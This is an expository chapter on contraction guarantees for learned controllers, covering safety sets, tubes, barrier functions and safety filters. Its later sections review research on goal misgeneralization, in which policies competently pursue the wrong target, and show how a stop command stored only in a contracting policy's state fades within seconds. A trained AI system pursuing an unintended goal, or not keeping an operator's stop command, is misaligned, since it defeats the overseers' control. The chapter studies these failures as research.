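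Two details in the paper's appendix remove the earlier doubt about whether this network contracts for all states and inputs. First, training keeps the norms of the weight matrices inside the product at or below 1, which supplies the missing limit. Second, the bound of −2.5 applies to twice the measured quantity, so the matching bound is −1.25, which the measured average of −2.18 satisfies. With the experiment's step size, these limits imply that each layer shrinks a difference in its own state to at most 0.58 times its previous size at each step.

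Contraction may not have caused the gain in accuracy. The ordinary GRU has no contraction guarantee, but when the researchers started copies of it in different states, the copies also converged in all 20 trials. The two networks therefore differed in architecture and in what the researchers could prove, but perhaps not much in how the effect of their starting states faded.

The convergence theorem also does not cover the robot's final position estimate, which the software computes by adding up the corrected movements. An error in any movement stays in the sum, which is the case L = 1 in the table of error bounds. A constant error of one millimetre per step would add up to about 1.7 metres over an average test run of some 1,700 steps, even though the network that produces the corrections is contracting.

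The researchers saw this difference between one-step and accumulated error during training. Past a certain point, networks whose one-step predictions on validation data kept improving produced worse trajectories, because they had begun to fit noise in the laser positions. The researchers therefore trained on the accumulated error over windows of 50 steps, about 17 seconds, and chose the final network by the accuracy of its whole trajectories.

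## Contraction and safety constraints

A contraction proof limits the distance between trajectories, and an accuracy bound limits the distance between a model and the real system, but neither limits where the system goes. A specification usually restricts which states the system may enter, for example by requiring a robot to avoid obstacles or a joint angle to stay within its range. The safe set is the set of states that the specification allows. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it forever, and *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) defines safety as forward invariance.

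The forward invariant set may have to be smaller than the safe set. A car one metre from a wall satisfies the specification even if it is heading for the wall at 30 metres per second, but it cannot stop in time. A safety proof therefore shows that trajectories never leave a specified set inside the safe set.

### Why neither property implies the other

Suppose a robot's position in the plane follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1·goal. The distance between two copies with the same goal shrinks by exactly a tenth at every step, so the system is contracting with α = 0.9 and K = 1. The robot starts at (−1, 0), its goal is (1, 0), and a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 0.3 is centered at the origin.

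After t steps the robot's horizontal position is 1 − 2·0.9^t. At step 4 this is −0.31, just outside the disc. At steps 5 to 9 it is −0.18, −0.06, 0.04, 0.14 and 0.23, all inside. The robot leaves the disc at step 10, at 0.303, and settles at the goal. A copy that starts at (−1, 0.2) also hits the obstacle, and contraction brings the two robots closer together as they pass through it.

A system that never moves, x(t+1) = x(t), can be safe without being contracting. Every set is forward invariant, so the system stays in any safe set that contains its starting states. Two trajectories that start at different states stay the same distance apart, so the system is not contracting.

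The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) notes the limitation that contraction methods typically address stability but not explicit constraints on the state.

Sampled positions can miss a collision. If the robot covered 70% of the remaining distance at each step, its recorded positions would be −1, 0.4, 0.82 and so on. None is inside the disc, but the robot drives through it between the first two. Kim recommends that a safety claim state whether it covers continuous motion or only the sampled instants.

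### Balls that trajectories cannot leave

Contraction can prove safety when the input is constant. A contracting model then has a single equilibrium, and every other trajectory gets closer to it at every step, measured in the metric P. A trajectory that starts within a P-distance r of the equilibrium therefore stays within r. The points within that distance form an ellipsoid in ordinary coordinates. If one such ellipsoid contains all the starting states and lies inside the safe set, the system is safe.

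For the robot, P-distance is ordinary distance and the settled state is the goal. The nearest point of the obstacle is 0.7 from the goal, so every start closer than 0.7 is safe. The start at (−1, 0) is 2 from the goal, and the ball of that radius contains the obstacle, so the argument does not show that this start is safe. The same is true of a start at (1, 2), which is equally far from the goal, although from there the robot moves straight down to the goal and never comes near the obstacle.

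The ball must be defined in the metric P, because an ordinary ball may not be forward invariant. The linear model from the first section, in which the first component becomes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and the second becomes 0, settles at zero. Suppose both components must stay between −1 and 1. The state (0, 0.9) lies inside an ordinary ball that satisfies these limits, but the next state, (1.8, 0), violates them. In the metric with weights 1 and 16, the set x₁² + 16x₂² ≤ 1 fits inside the limits and is forward invariant. It contains values of x₂ only up to 0.25 in magnitude, because the metric accounts for the transient growth.

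The ball of radius r stays forward invariant if each disturbance has a P-size of at most (1 − α)·r, because contraction brings the state inwards by at least as much as the disturbance can push it out. The robot's ball of radius 0.7 therefore stays invariant under disturbances of up to 0.07 per step. A change of input breaks this argument because it moves the centre of the ball. For example, a robot at rest at (−1, 0) is inside an invariant ball while its goal is (−1, 0), and it collides only after someone changes the goal to (1, 0).

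Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such a set to train controllers for a cart balancing a pole and for a four-legged robot. They choose P so that the set s'Ps ≤ 1 lies inside the limits on the state s. A linear controller makes a linear model of the machine contract in the metric defined by P, and a learned correction adds to its commands. The reward penalizes the correction whenever s'Ps is larger than the linear model predicts.

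If the linear part multiplies distance by 0.9 at each step, it multiplies squared distance by 0.81. The state then stays in the set as long as its squared distance never exceeds the linear prediction by more than 0.19, since 0.81·1 + 0.19 = 1. Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes this limit on the excess at every step. Training penalizes a large excess but does not rule it out, so a designer still has to show that the limit holds at every state the machine can reach.

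### Tubes around a planned trajectory

Most robots have to follow a planned trajectory, so the centre of the ball moves along it. The disturbance bound then gives a tube of known radius around the plan, and the real trajectory must stay inside it. The proof compares two trajectories of the closed loop, one that follows the plan without disturbances and one that is disturbed. If both start in the same state, they are never more than K·w/(1 − α) apart, where w is the largest disturbance.

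With K = 2, α = 0.9 and w = 0.02, the tube radius is 2·0.02/0.1 = 0.4. Suppose the robot's planned path around the disc is a half circle of radius 0.8. The clearance, the smallest distance between the plan and the disc, is 0.5, so the real robot stays at least 0.1 away. If the half circle has a radius of 0.6 instead, the clearance is 0.3 and the tube overlaps the disc. The bound then doesn't determine whether the robot will collide with the disc.

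For a short motion the bound is tighter, since deviations take time to build up. After t steps it is 0.4·(1 − 0.9^t), which stays below 0.3 for the first 13 steps, so a plan with a clearance of 0.3 is safe if it is past the obstacle by then. An initial error loosens the bound at first. If the robot starts 0.3 off the plan, the bound begins at 0.6 and takes seven steps to fall below 0.5, so the plan must not pass close to the obstacle before that.

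The argument needs several premises besides contraction of the model:

- The plan keeps the stated clearance at every step, and the loop could follow it exactly if there were no disturbances.
- The closed loop of machine and controller is contracting, with the stated K and α. As the chapter on feedback showed, a contracting network inside the controller does not ensure this.
- The contraction proof holds everywhere in the tube.
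- The bound w covers everything that shifts the next state, including wind, sensor noise and errors in the model.
- The clearance allows for the whole body of the robot and for its motion between time steps.

The third premise can be hard to meet when a proof covers only a stated region. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple way to check it with ordinary distances. If every state within a distance R of the plan lies inside the verified box, the bound holds for starts within R divided by the overshoot factor, which is about 7 for their drone. If the drone should hover level in the middle of the box, where roll and pitch may reach 22.5 degrees (0.39 radians), R is at most 0.39 and the drone must start within about 0.056 of the plan. This distance combines metres, metres per second and radians. A calculation with the metric itself may allow starts farther from the plan.

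*Tubes without contraction.* A controller can use a tube even when state differences grow, if it replans often. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) starts from a controller that plans several steps ahead, executes the first command, then replans from the newly measured state. This takes a lot of computation, so the paper trains a feedforward network to copy the controller and treats the copying error as a disturbance.

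The copying errors add up over the planned steps just as a learned model's one-step errors do. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference in state. If L = 1.1 and each copying error shifts the next state by at most 0.02, the deviation from the plan is at most 0.32 after ten steps and 1.15 after 20. The planner keeps the planned states this far from their limits. Because the planner replans from the measured state at every step, the tube only has to cover the planning horizon.

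Alsmeier and colleagues prove that the set of states from which the planner can find a solution is forward invariant despite the copying error. The proof requires a bound on that error at every state, which they derive from dense training data and limits on how fast the controller and the network can vary. When L is above 1, a long horizon can make the required distance so large that no plan satisfies it. They tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor with four state variables.

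When the equations are learned from data, a bound on every possible disturbance may be unavailable. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) uses a contraction metric and a statistical model of the dynamics to build a tube that contains the true trajectory with a probability the designer chooses. In the simulations of *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), 96.7% of the test trajectories stayed inside the tube, but most left it when the controller did not compensate for the uncertainty. A trajectory that leaves the tube may still avoid a collision, but the safety argument no longer applies to it.

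### Barrier functions

A barrier function is a certificate for forward invariance, much as the metric P is a certificate for contraction. It is a smooth function h of the state that is zero or positive on a chosen set and negative outside. For a machine that moves continuously, the condition is that at every state in the set, some allowed command achieves

dh/dt ≥ −c·h,

where c is a positive constant. (More generally, the right side can be minus any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) At the boundary h is 0, so the condition does not let h fall any further. Inside the set h may fall, but ever more slowly as the boundary gets closer. If the controller always picks commands that satisfy the condition, and these vary regularly enough with the state, the set is forward invariant.

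Now let the robot's command be its velocity, and let h = |x|² − 0.09, which is zero at the edge of the disc. If the robot is at distance p from the centre and moves straight toward it at speed v, then dh/dt = −2pv. With c = 1, the condition limits v to (p² − 0.09)/(2p). The limit is 0.46 at p = 1, 0.16 at p = 0.5, 0.05 at p = 0.35 and zero at the edge.

Engineers often enforce the condition with a safety filter, which passes on the original controller's command if it satisfies the condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. With this filter, the robot that starts at (−1, 0) slows down as it approaches the disc and comes to rest against it at (−0.3, 0), so it stays safe but never reaches its goal.

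A copy that starts slightly above the horizontal axis reaches the goal by going over the top of the disc, and one that starts slightly below goes underneath. If the two start 0.002 apart, they are at least 0.6 apart as they pass the disc, so K would have to be at least 300. Closer starts would require an even larger K, so no finite value works. The filter therefore makes the original loop safe but no longer contracting.

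This conflict does not depend on the choice of filter. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, explain why no controller that varies regularly with the state can keep the safe set forward invariant and also bring every start in it to the goal when the unsafe set includes a bounded, isolated piece, such as an obstacle the robot can circle. If every robot in a ring around the obstacle moved to the goal, the ring would deform continuously to a single point, which is impossible without passing over the obstacle.

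If a closed loop with a constant input is contracting for all states, it converges to the same state from every initial state. By this result, in continuous time it must send some safe initial states through the obstacle. The tube argument avoids this conflict by covering only initial states near a plan that already passes the obstacle on one side. A controller that switches abruptly between commands can also avoid it.

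Even without obstacles, separate certificates for stability and safety do not guarantee that every state has a command satisfying both conditions. Mestres and Cortés give a counterexample.

A set can also be safe even when a candidate function fails the barrier condition. In the system dx/dt = xy + 1, where a command controls y, x rises at rate 1 whenever x = 0, so no trajectory can leave the set x ≥ 0. But the obvious choice, h = x, is not a barrier function. The permitted rate of decrease depends only on x, while at any fixed positive x, the rate xy + 1 can be arbitrarily negative if y is negative enough. Mestres and Cortés fix this by letting the permitted rate also depend on the size of the state.

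### Assumptions behind barrier guarantees

The barrier theorem requires that a suitable command exist at every state in the set. Kim's review argues that researchers often assume this instead of proving it. Such a paper assumes that a safe controller exists, so its theorem only restates the assumption. Kim therefore calls a function chosen from the geometry alone a "candidate" and reserves the term "barrier function" for one checked against the machine's dynamics and limits.

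The check matters when a system has inertia. Suppose a vehicle's distance p from a wall must stay at or above zero, and the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². Under the candidate h = p, every position in front of the wall counts as safe at any speed. But a vehicle approaching at v metres per second needs v²/2 metres to stop, so one that is 1 metre away and moving at 2 m/s will hit the wall whatever command it is given. Among states where the vehicle is moving towards the wall, the largest forward invariant set contains only those with p ≥ v²/2.

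A large constant c lets the vehicle approach the wall quickly, but may later require harder braking than it can deliver. If c is small, the vehicle slows down far from the wall and takes longer to approach.

Kim tested this in simulations with ten circular obstacles in a 10-by-10-metre square, using 100 random trials per setting. One group of robots took velocity commands and stopped instantly when the command was zero. The other robot took acceleration commands. The comparison method only required the predicted position to be clear of obstacles.

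| Robot | Method | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity commands | Predicted position must be clear | 0% |
| Velocity commands | Barrier condition, c from 1 to 5 | 0% |
| Acceleration commands | Predicted position must be clear | 87–93% |
| Acceleration commands | Barrier condition, c = 1 or 2 | 0% |
| Acceleration commands | Barrier condition, c = 5 | 50–82% |

A robot that stops at zero command, like the system that never moves, can always stay safe among fixed obstacles by standing still. Experiments on such robots therefore provide little evidence for a theorem about machines with inertia, though Kim finds that papers often use them to support one. The ranges in the table cover speed limits from 1 to 5 m/s. The zeros for c = 1 and 2 do not prove that those settings are valid, because 100 trials cannot establish forward invariance.

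Kim identifies further gaps. If a controller solves an optimization problem at every step, the designer must prove that a solution will always exist, because without one the controller has no defined command. Rounding and sudden changes in the solver's answer can also break the regularity that the theorem requires. Penalizing unsafe behaviour in a training objective is weaker still, because training can accept some unsafe behaviour in exchange for better performance.

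A second simulation measured the effect of such a penalty. A robot taking velocity commands moved among 20 moving obstacles, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy that collided in 19.4% of 500 episodes. Adding a barrier-based term to the reward reduced the collision rate to 15.6%. Adding a safety filter to the ordinary policy instead reduced it to 10.8%, and using both reduced it to 9.8%. Kim attributes the collisions that remained with the filter to constraints that conflict when the robot's speed is limited and to the use of discrete time steps.

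### Constraints enforced only on sampled disturbances

Designers who use contracting networks sometimes add constraints through the training problem. In an example from Revay and colleagues, a REN controls a linear plant through the Youla construction, so the network receives only prediction errors. The controller must keep the plant's output close to zero after sudden disturbances, while its command u always satisfies |u| ≤ 5.

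The network is one of their random RENs, with 50 state variables and 500 neurons, and they train only its output layer. The command u is then a linear function of the trained weights, so the limit |u| ≤ 5 becomes a set of linear constraints and the problem is convex. The training signal lasts 25,000 steps, and the disturbance changes every 50 steps to a new value drawn between −10 and 10. The optimizer enforces the limit only along this signal.

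The stability proof covers every disturbance, but no such proof covers the limit on the command, so a stable controller can still exceed that limit. For example, the controller q(t+1) = −0.8q(t) + e(t), with command u(t) = 3q(t), is contracting with α = 0.8. If its input e stays within [−1, 1] and holds each value for 50 steps, |u| never exceeds about 4.3. If e instead alternates between 1 and −1 at every step, |u| approaches 15. A test using only held disturbances would miss these larger commands, even though the alternating disturbances are no larger than the held ones.

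In Revay and colleagues' test, the REN's nonlinearity let it respond strongly to small disturbances, returning the output to zero quickly, and more cautiously to large ones, to respect the limit. A linear controller's response is proportional to the disturbance, so respecting the limit under large disturbances made it too weak against small ones, and the output did not return to zero.

If the plant is already stable and needs no base controller, the designer could guarantee the command limit by clipping the network's output at −5 and 5 and feeding the clipped command to the observer. The loop would still be contracting, because clipping never increases the difference between two signals. Limits on the plant's state are harder to guarantee, because no similar operation on the command enforces them directly.

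### Contracting robot motion with learned safe regions

In *Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues teach robots motions from human demonstrations. Their network outputs a Jacobian of the velocity field that is always negative definite, and numerical integration turns it into a velocity, so the motion contracts whatever the network's weights are. The motion can still take a wrong route to the target. One version of the network, with an asymmetric Jacobian, took a shortcut outside the region the demonstrations covered before it converged.

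A separate matrix handles obstacles by multiplying the velocity. At the surface of an obstacle, it removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle and doubles the part along the surface. The effect fades with distance. No trajectory can then enter the obstacle, so the obstacle-free region is forward invariant. In a two-dimensional test with an obstacle that completely blocked the demonstrated path, the motion went around it and reached the target.

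The method also treats places far from the demonstrations as unsafe. A generative network compresses the demonstrated poses into a few coordinates and estimates its uncertainty, which grows away from the data. The modified velocity field steers away from regions of high uncertainty as well as from obstacles. An operator can add or move obstacles without retraining the generative network. The safe set is learned from data, so its value depends on whether the demonstrations cover the places where the robot can safely go.

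Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues state that the modified field preserves contraction. They acknowledge that obstacles can rule out a field that is contracting everywhere, but say that trajectories in the same connected part of the free space still contract. This cannot hold in the sense of contraction used here, because the region outside a disc in the plane is connected, yet copies that pass the disc on opposite sides separate, as they do with the safety filter. The robot that heads straight for the disc would again stop in front of it. They describe similar unwanted resting points at hollows in an obstacle's surface, and add a sideways push that switches on when the speed approaches zero.

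### Networks and supervisors that enforce constraints

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, take a different approach and build the barrier condition into the controller network. They use the fact that, for many machines, this condition and the typical limits on the command are linear inequalities in the command. If the network's raw output satisfies all the inequalities, the controller uses it. Otherwise, a final layer computes several corrected commands, discards those that break an inequality, and picks the remaining one closest to the raw output.

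Like the REN's contraction, this property holds for any weights, trained or not. A second network learns how quickly the machine may approach the boundary, replacing a constant c that an engineer would have to tune. Zhao and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant if the designer supplies a valid barrier function and if, at every state, some command satisfies all the inequalities. The vehicle one metre from the wall at 2 m/s violates the second condition, so no final layer can keep it safe.

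In a simulation with three obstacles and velocity commands, the controller never violated a constraint. An ordinary network with a penalty for violations broke constraints in 2.7% of the checks. The new controller also followed the desired commands more closely than two versions of a conventional safety filter, with an average cost of 226 against 379 for the better-tuned version and 1,095 for the other. Standing still is safe for this robot. A second test used a seven-state model of a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, and the controller kept it within its flight boundaries throughout.

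A supervisor can also add safety to a learned motion that has no guarantee of its own. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides the positions and velocities of a robot arm's hand into a grid. Before the robot starts, a program computes the grid cells from which the hand can reach the goal without a collision, despite any disturbance within a given bound, and stores suitable accelerations for each. While the robot runs, the supervisor checks whether the learned motion's next command would keep the hand within these cells and, if not, substitutes one of the stored accelerations.

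The evaluation covered 300 simulated motions, most of them with obstacles, pushes or both. The supervised robot had no collisions and completed 95.7% of the tasks. A filter that combined a barrier function with a stability condition collided in 18% of the trials and completed 65.7% of the tasks. The comparison is not entirely even, because the filter used settings from an earlier paper and had extra slack in its constraints, which allowed it to violate them so that its optimization would always have a solution.

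Kumar and colleagues list the premises of their guarantee. The grid model must include every motion the real hand could make, and its safe and goal regions must represent the real ones soundly. The arm must deliver each commanded acceleration to within the assumed disturbance bound. The map of the workspace must match the real one, and the safety margin must cover the size of the hand and any tool. If obstacles move, the program must recompute the table fast enough and always find a solution. The guarantee covers only the hand, and some tasks failed because of limits on the arm's joints, which the grid does not represent.

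## Contraction and the goal a policy pursues

A controller can be stable, predict accurately and stay inside its safe set while doing the wrong task. For example, a delivery robot may drive smoothly and without collisions but always go to last month's loading bay instead of the current one.

A policy is the rule that turns a controller's observations into actions. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which an optimizer adjusts the weights to increase a numerical reward. The reward, the training situations and the order of training all influence which task the policy learns, but a built-in contraction guarantee does not depend on any of them.

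### One certificate for a reward and its negative

Direct parameterization is a formula that makes the policy contracting at every weight setting. Training therefore produces a contracting policy whether the optimizer maximizes a reward or its negative, so the certificate is no evidence about which reward the designer used.

In a small example, the plant is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the policy receives only the prediction error e, which follows e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t). The policy is u = k·e with k = 0.5·tanh(θ), where θ is the single trained weight, so k lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for any real θ. For every such k, each step shrinks the distance between two copies of the loop to at most 0.81 of its previous value. The same certificate therefore holds for all θ, with ordinary distance as the metric, α = 0.81 and K = 1.

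Suppose a disturbance moves the plant's state x from 0 to 1, and the reward is minus the sum of x² over all later steps.

| Training objective | Resulting k | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | 0 | 0.33 |
| The reward | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| The negative of the reward | approaches 0.5 | approaches 1.96 |

The third policy is nearly 30 times worse than the second at the intended task, and the same certificate covers both.

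Barbara and colleagues aim for a design that stays stable regardless of the reward, the data and the optimization algorithm, so that a poor choice of any of these cannot destabilize the machine. The stability proof therefore cannot be used to detect a poor choice.

The argument is weaker for a policy that is checked for contraction after ordinary training, because some weight settings would fail. A reward that favours ever larger movements might produce a policy that fails, so passing is some evidence that training did not use such a reward. Passing still does not show which target the policy pursues. For example, the loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1g contracts at the same rate whether training has set the target g to 1 or to −1.

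### What stability excludes

A stability proof that covers the whole loop does rule out some bad behaviour, such as runaway growth. In the small example, a constant disturbance of 1 eventually moves the plant to 0.8 under the well-trained policy, to 2 with no correction, and to almost 4 under the policy trained on the negated reward. Whatever the value of θ, a disturbance of at most 1 cannot push the plant past 4. That limit is useful to a designer if every state up to 4 is safe.

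In a contracting loop, the effect of a brief disturbance also fades. In the non-contracting model x(t+1) = 1.5·tanh(x(t)) + u(t), a short pulse can permanently move the state from one of its two stable resting points to the other. A controller with such a state could stay in the wrong mode long after a sensor glitch.

Neither exclusion touches a policy that travels steadily to the wrong place, or one that does its task badly within the bound.

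### Training on a cost that ignores stability

Barbara and colleagues tested how far the architecture can make up for a cost function that leaves out stability. Their simulated plant has three state variables, and noisy sensors measure two of them. A simple base controller stabilizes the plant. They trained a Youla-REN, in which a contracting network adds corrections to the base controller's commands. The cost function penalized control effort but not the plant's state. It was the size of the command plus 500 times any amount by which the command exceeded a soft limit.

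The policy that minimizes this cost always outputs zero, which leaves the plant unstable. Without control, the plant has an equilibrium where the first and third variables equal 1 and the second equals 0. Deviations from it can grow by a factor of e about every 1.6 seconds, and in one direction the state then diverges.

The learned policy had a much lower loss than the base controller and kept the plant stable. It held the command near zero and exceeded the soft limits only slightly and briefly. The optimizer could not reach the zero policy because every policy in the family stabilizes the plant. The network receives only prediction errors, so its correction settles to a constant when they fade, while the base controller continues to respond to the plant.

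Stability came from the architecture and held throughout training. The cost function imposed the soft limits, and the optimizer still violated them at some steps despite a penalty of 500 per unit.

A cost function that rewarded effort would also have produced a stable policy, but with much larger commands. With an ordinary network, engineers sometimes discover a badly chosen reward because the machine shakes or diverges in testing. A policy with built-in stability looks well behaved under any reward, so engineers lose this warning sign.

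### Recovery from unfamiliar states

Contraction still makes small errors decay, which ordinary imitation of an expert often fails to do. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into the actions of simulated robots on twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. The measurement was inconclusive in most states. In the rest, growth was more common than decay, and letting the policy replan after the error rarely turned growth into clear decay. Goyal concludes that designers should train recovery explicitly.

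One alternative is to build recovery into the policy. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) does this by using a recurrent equilibrium network to generate a robot's planned path. The output layers preserve the network's contraction, so plans from different starting states converge to one another. A separate low-level controller makes the robot follow the plan.

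The tests compared this policy with ordinary imitation and with two methods that guarantee arrival at the target but place no condition on the route. They used handwriting motions in two dimensions and robot-arm motions with 14 state variables. The unfamiliar starting states differed from the demonstrated ones by up to a tenth of the starting state's size. The table gives the mean squared deviation from the demonstrations.

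| Policy | Handwriting, familiar starts | Handwriting, unfamiliar starts | Robot arm, familiar starts | Robot arm, unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 0.04 | 8.63 | 1.75 | 44.98 |
| Stable target (SNDS) | 0.02 | 2.73 | 2.42 | 6.88 |
| Stable target (SDS-EF) | 0.03 | 1.78 | 3.30 | 11.10 |
| Contracting | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 2.68 |

The contracting policy performs about as well as the best alternative from familiar starts, and has between a fifth and two fifths of its error from unfamiliar ones. Abyaneh and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. The bound is the error on the demonstrations plus a term that grows with K and with the distance to the new start, and shrinks with faster contraction. For handwriting, the bound is 0.49 and the measured error is 0.32. Because they estimated K by sampling, the theorem does not guarantee the computed bounds.

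In a similar method for reinforcement learning, *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to do a handstand while a second network learned a contraction metric, and they penalized violations of the contraction condition. The reward encouraged the robot to stay near its starting position. Robots trained with the same reward by three other methods drifted off the platform, while the contraction-trained robot stayed within a small circle. The penalty applies to states sampled in simulation, so it gives weaker assurance of contraction than a construction that guarantees it for all weights, but it improved the robot's performance on the rewarded task.

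A diffusion policy computes an action by refining random noise over many small steps. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) encourages contraction across those steps. This improved learning, including when data were scarce, though the result depends on a well-chosen penalty weight. The contraction occurs within the calculation of an action, so it does not imply that the robot's trajectories converge over time.

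Path tracking shows most clearly that converging to a goal is separate from choosing it. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) trains a policy with a reward for reducing its distance from a reference path, measured in a learned contraction metric. The policy tracked paths better than established methods in simulations ranging from a car with four state variables to a quadrotor with ten, and in tests on wheeled, flapping-wing and six-legged robots. The method takes the path as given and makes the robot converge to it, whether or not following that path is useful.

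### Convergence to the wrong destination

If the demonstrations or the reward specify the wrong target, contraction makes the robot return to it. Suppose the designer wanted the robot to settle at 1, but the target g in x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1g is −1. If a person pushes the robot to 0.9, it reaches −0.77 after 20 steps and −0.99 after 50. Faster contraction would undo the correction sooner.

Abyaneh and colleagues report a related effect. Some of their demonstrations do not end at a common target, and a policy trained on 50 of them contracts to an average behaviour. Their planner receives no input after the starting state, so it has a single resting point. An average works well for some tasks, but if a gripper's demonstrations pick up objects in two places, there may be no object at the midpoint.

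A policy with a camera can avoid this by computing its target from what it observes. Contraction allows that, but neither contraction nor a gain bound requires the policy to use the camera.

### Competent policies with unintended goals

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained policy remains competent in new situations but behaves as if it had a different goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known case from a video game. The agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, but in training an agent would have earned it whether its goal was to collect the coin or to reach the end.

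Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a condition under which ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Let p be the fraction of training situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and scale the total reward per episode to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the wrong goal then has an average reward at most p below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible average, and p is at most ε, it can stop at this one. For example, if the coin is away from its usual place in one level out of 1,000, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, not that it will.

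Their experiments show that it can happen in practice. A simulated mouse was trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. In a second maze task, 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a remedy in which an adversary picks the situations the policy trains on. It picks those with high regret, meaning a large gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward. These include situations where the policy follows the wrong goal. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal for any mixture of the same situations. Contraction does not guarantee near-optimal reward. This result does so in use if the situations available in training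 include those met in use and the reward is right in the rare ones.

Real adversaries fall short of the ideal. In the first maze task, all the regret-based methods tested succeeded when only 1% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. But in a harder task with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly. If no training maze had the cheese elsewhere, the adversary could help only if it could edit mazes to create such a maze.

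A policy can pursue the wrong goal even when its final training stage uses the correct reward, because earlier training can still influence its preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on one object and then on another. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs, many of them new. A single score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded.

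Robots that follow written instructions show the same pattern. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six models that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. When they made the requested object trade places with another, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been. The sixth usually did too, reaching the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

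That sixth model's internal attention followed the object to its new position, but a more direct path from the instruction to the action pulled the arm back to the familiar spot. Under a stricter count, blocking this path raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200. Blocking it made almost no difference when objects were in their usual places, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Tests in familiar scenes would therefore not have exposed the problem. Strengthening the path through the image and suppressing the direct one raised task success after such swaps from 16.6% to 40.8%.

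Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ManipScope*, tested for the same fault by changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. From each of 1,000 starting states, they asked for each candidate object in turn. Ten robot policies followed all the instructions for a state only 3.9% of the time, while choosing objects at random would have given 16%. A policy that always picks the same object can score below chance, because it never follows all the instructions for a state. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 succeeded 88% of the time, so the requests were feasible. Missing manipulation skills did not explain the failures.

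These robot models have no contraction certificates, so the experiments do not measure what a certificate would change. But the arms usually moved competently to an object and picked the wrong one, and a proof that their motion converges would not have addressed that fault.

### A stop command that fades

An operator may want to change what a policy does while it runs, most urgently by telling it to stop. If the policy stores that command only in its internal state, contraction erases the command.

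Suppose two copies of a contracting model with K = 1 and α = 0.95 are identical until one receives a stop signal for a single step. If their states are then a distance D apart and both copies receive the same inputs from then on, the states are at most 0.95^t·D apart after t steps. Less than half the difference remains after 14 steps, and at most 0.6% after 100 steps, which is two seconds at 50 steps per second. The same bound would apply if a gust of wind or a sensor glitch had caused the difference.

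Doubling the signal's strength makes its effect last only about 14 steps longer. Slower contraction would also make the effect last longer, but it would greatly loosen the disturbance bound. To keep half the effect for an hour at 50 steps per second, α would have to be about 0.999996, which would raise the factor 1/(1 − α) in the bound from 20 to about 260,000. Repeating the signal many times and then stopping does not work either. By a lemma of Miller and Hardt, if each input shifts the next state by at most 1, the last 149 inputs determine the state to within 0.01 when α = 0.95.

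A recurrent network can store a value for longer if it gives up contraction. According to *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), a network with a continuous range of resting states can hold any value in that range indefinitely, but almost any small change to its equations destroys this ability. Networks close to this ideal forget slowly, and the paper bounds their error. The model with two resting points holds its one bit more robustly, but a glitch can flip it.

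A policy can also retain memory through its inputs. A stopped robot's sensors read zero speed, and the policy may have learned to stay still when the speed is zero. In *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026), the limit for sequence models applies only to memory that a contracting recurrence generates internally, so long memory can still enter through the input stream. A proof that the robot and policy contract as one loop also rules out this kind of memory, because the robot's speed is then part of the contracting state.

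The operator can instead keep the stop signal on as a constant input. The model then settles at one state, so the effect lasts as long as the signal. In the simple model x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + 0.05s(t), starting from x = 0, holding s at 1 brings x above 0.5 after 14 steps and then toward 1. This solves the memory problem, but how the policy responds to the signal still depends on training, because a policy that has learned to ignore s can contract just as well.

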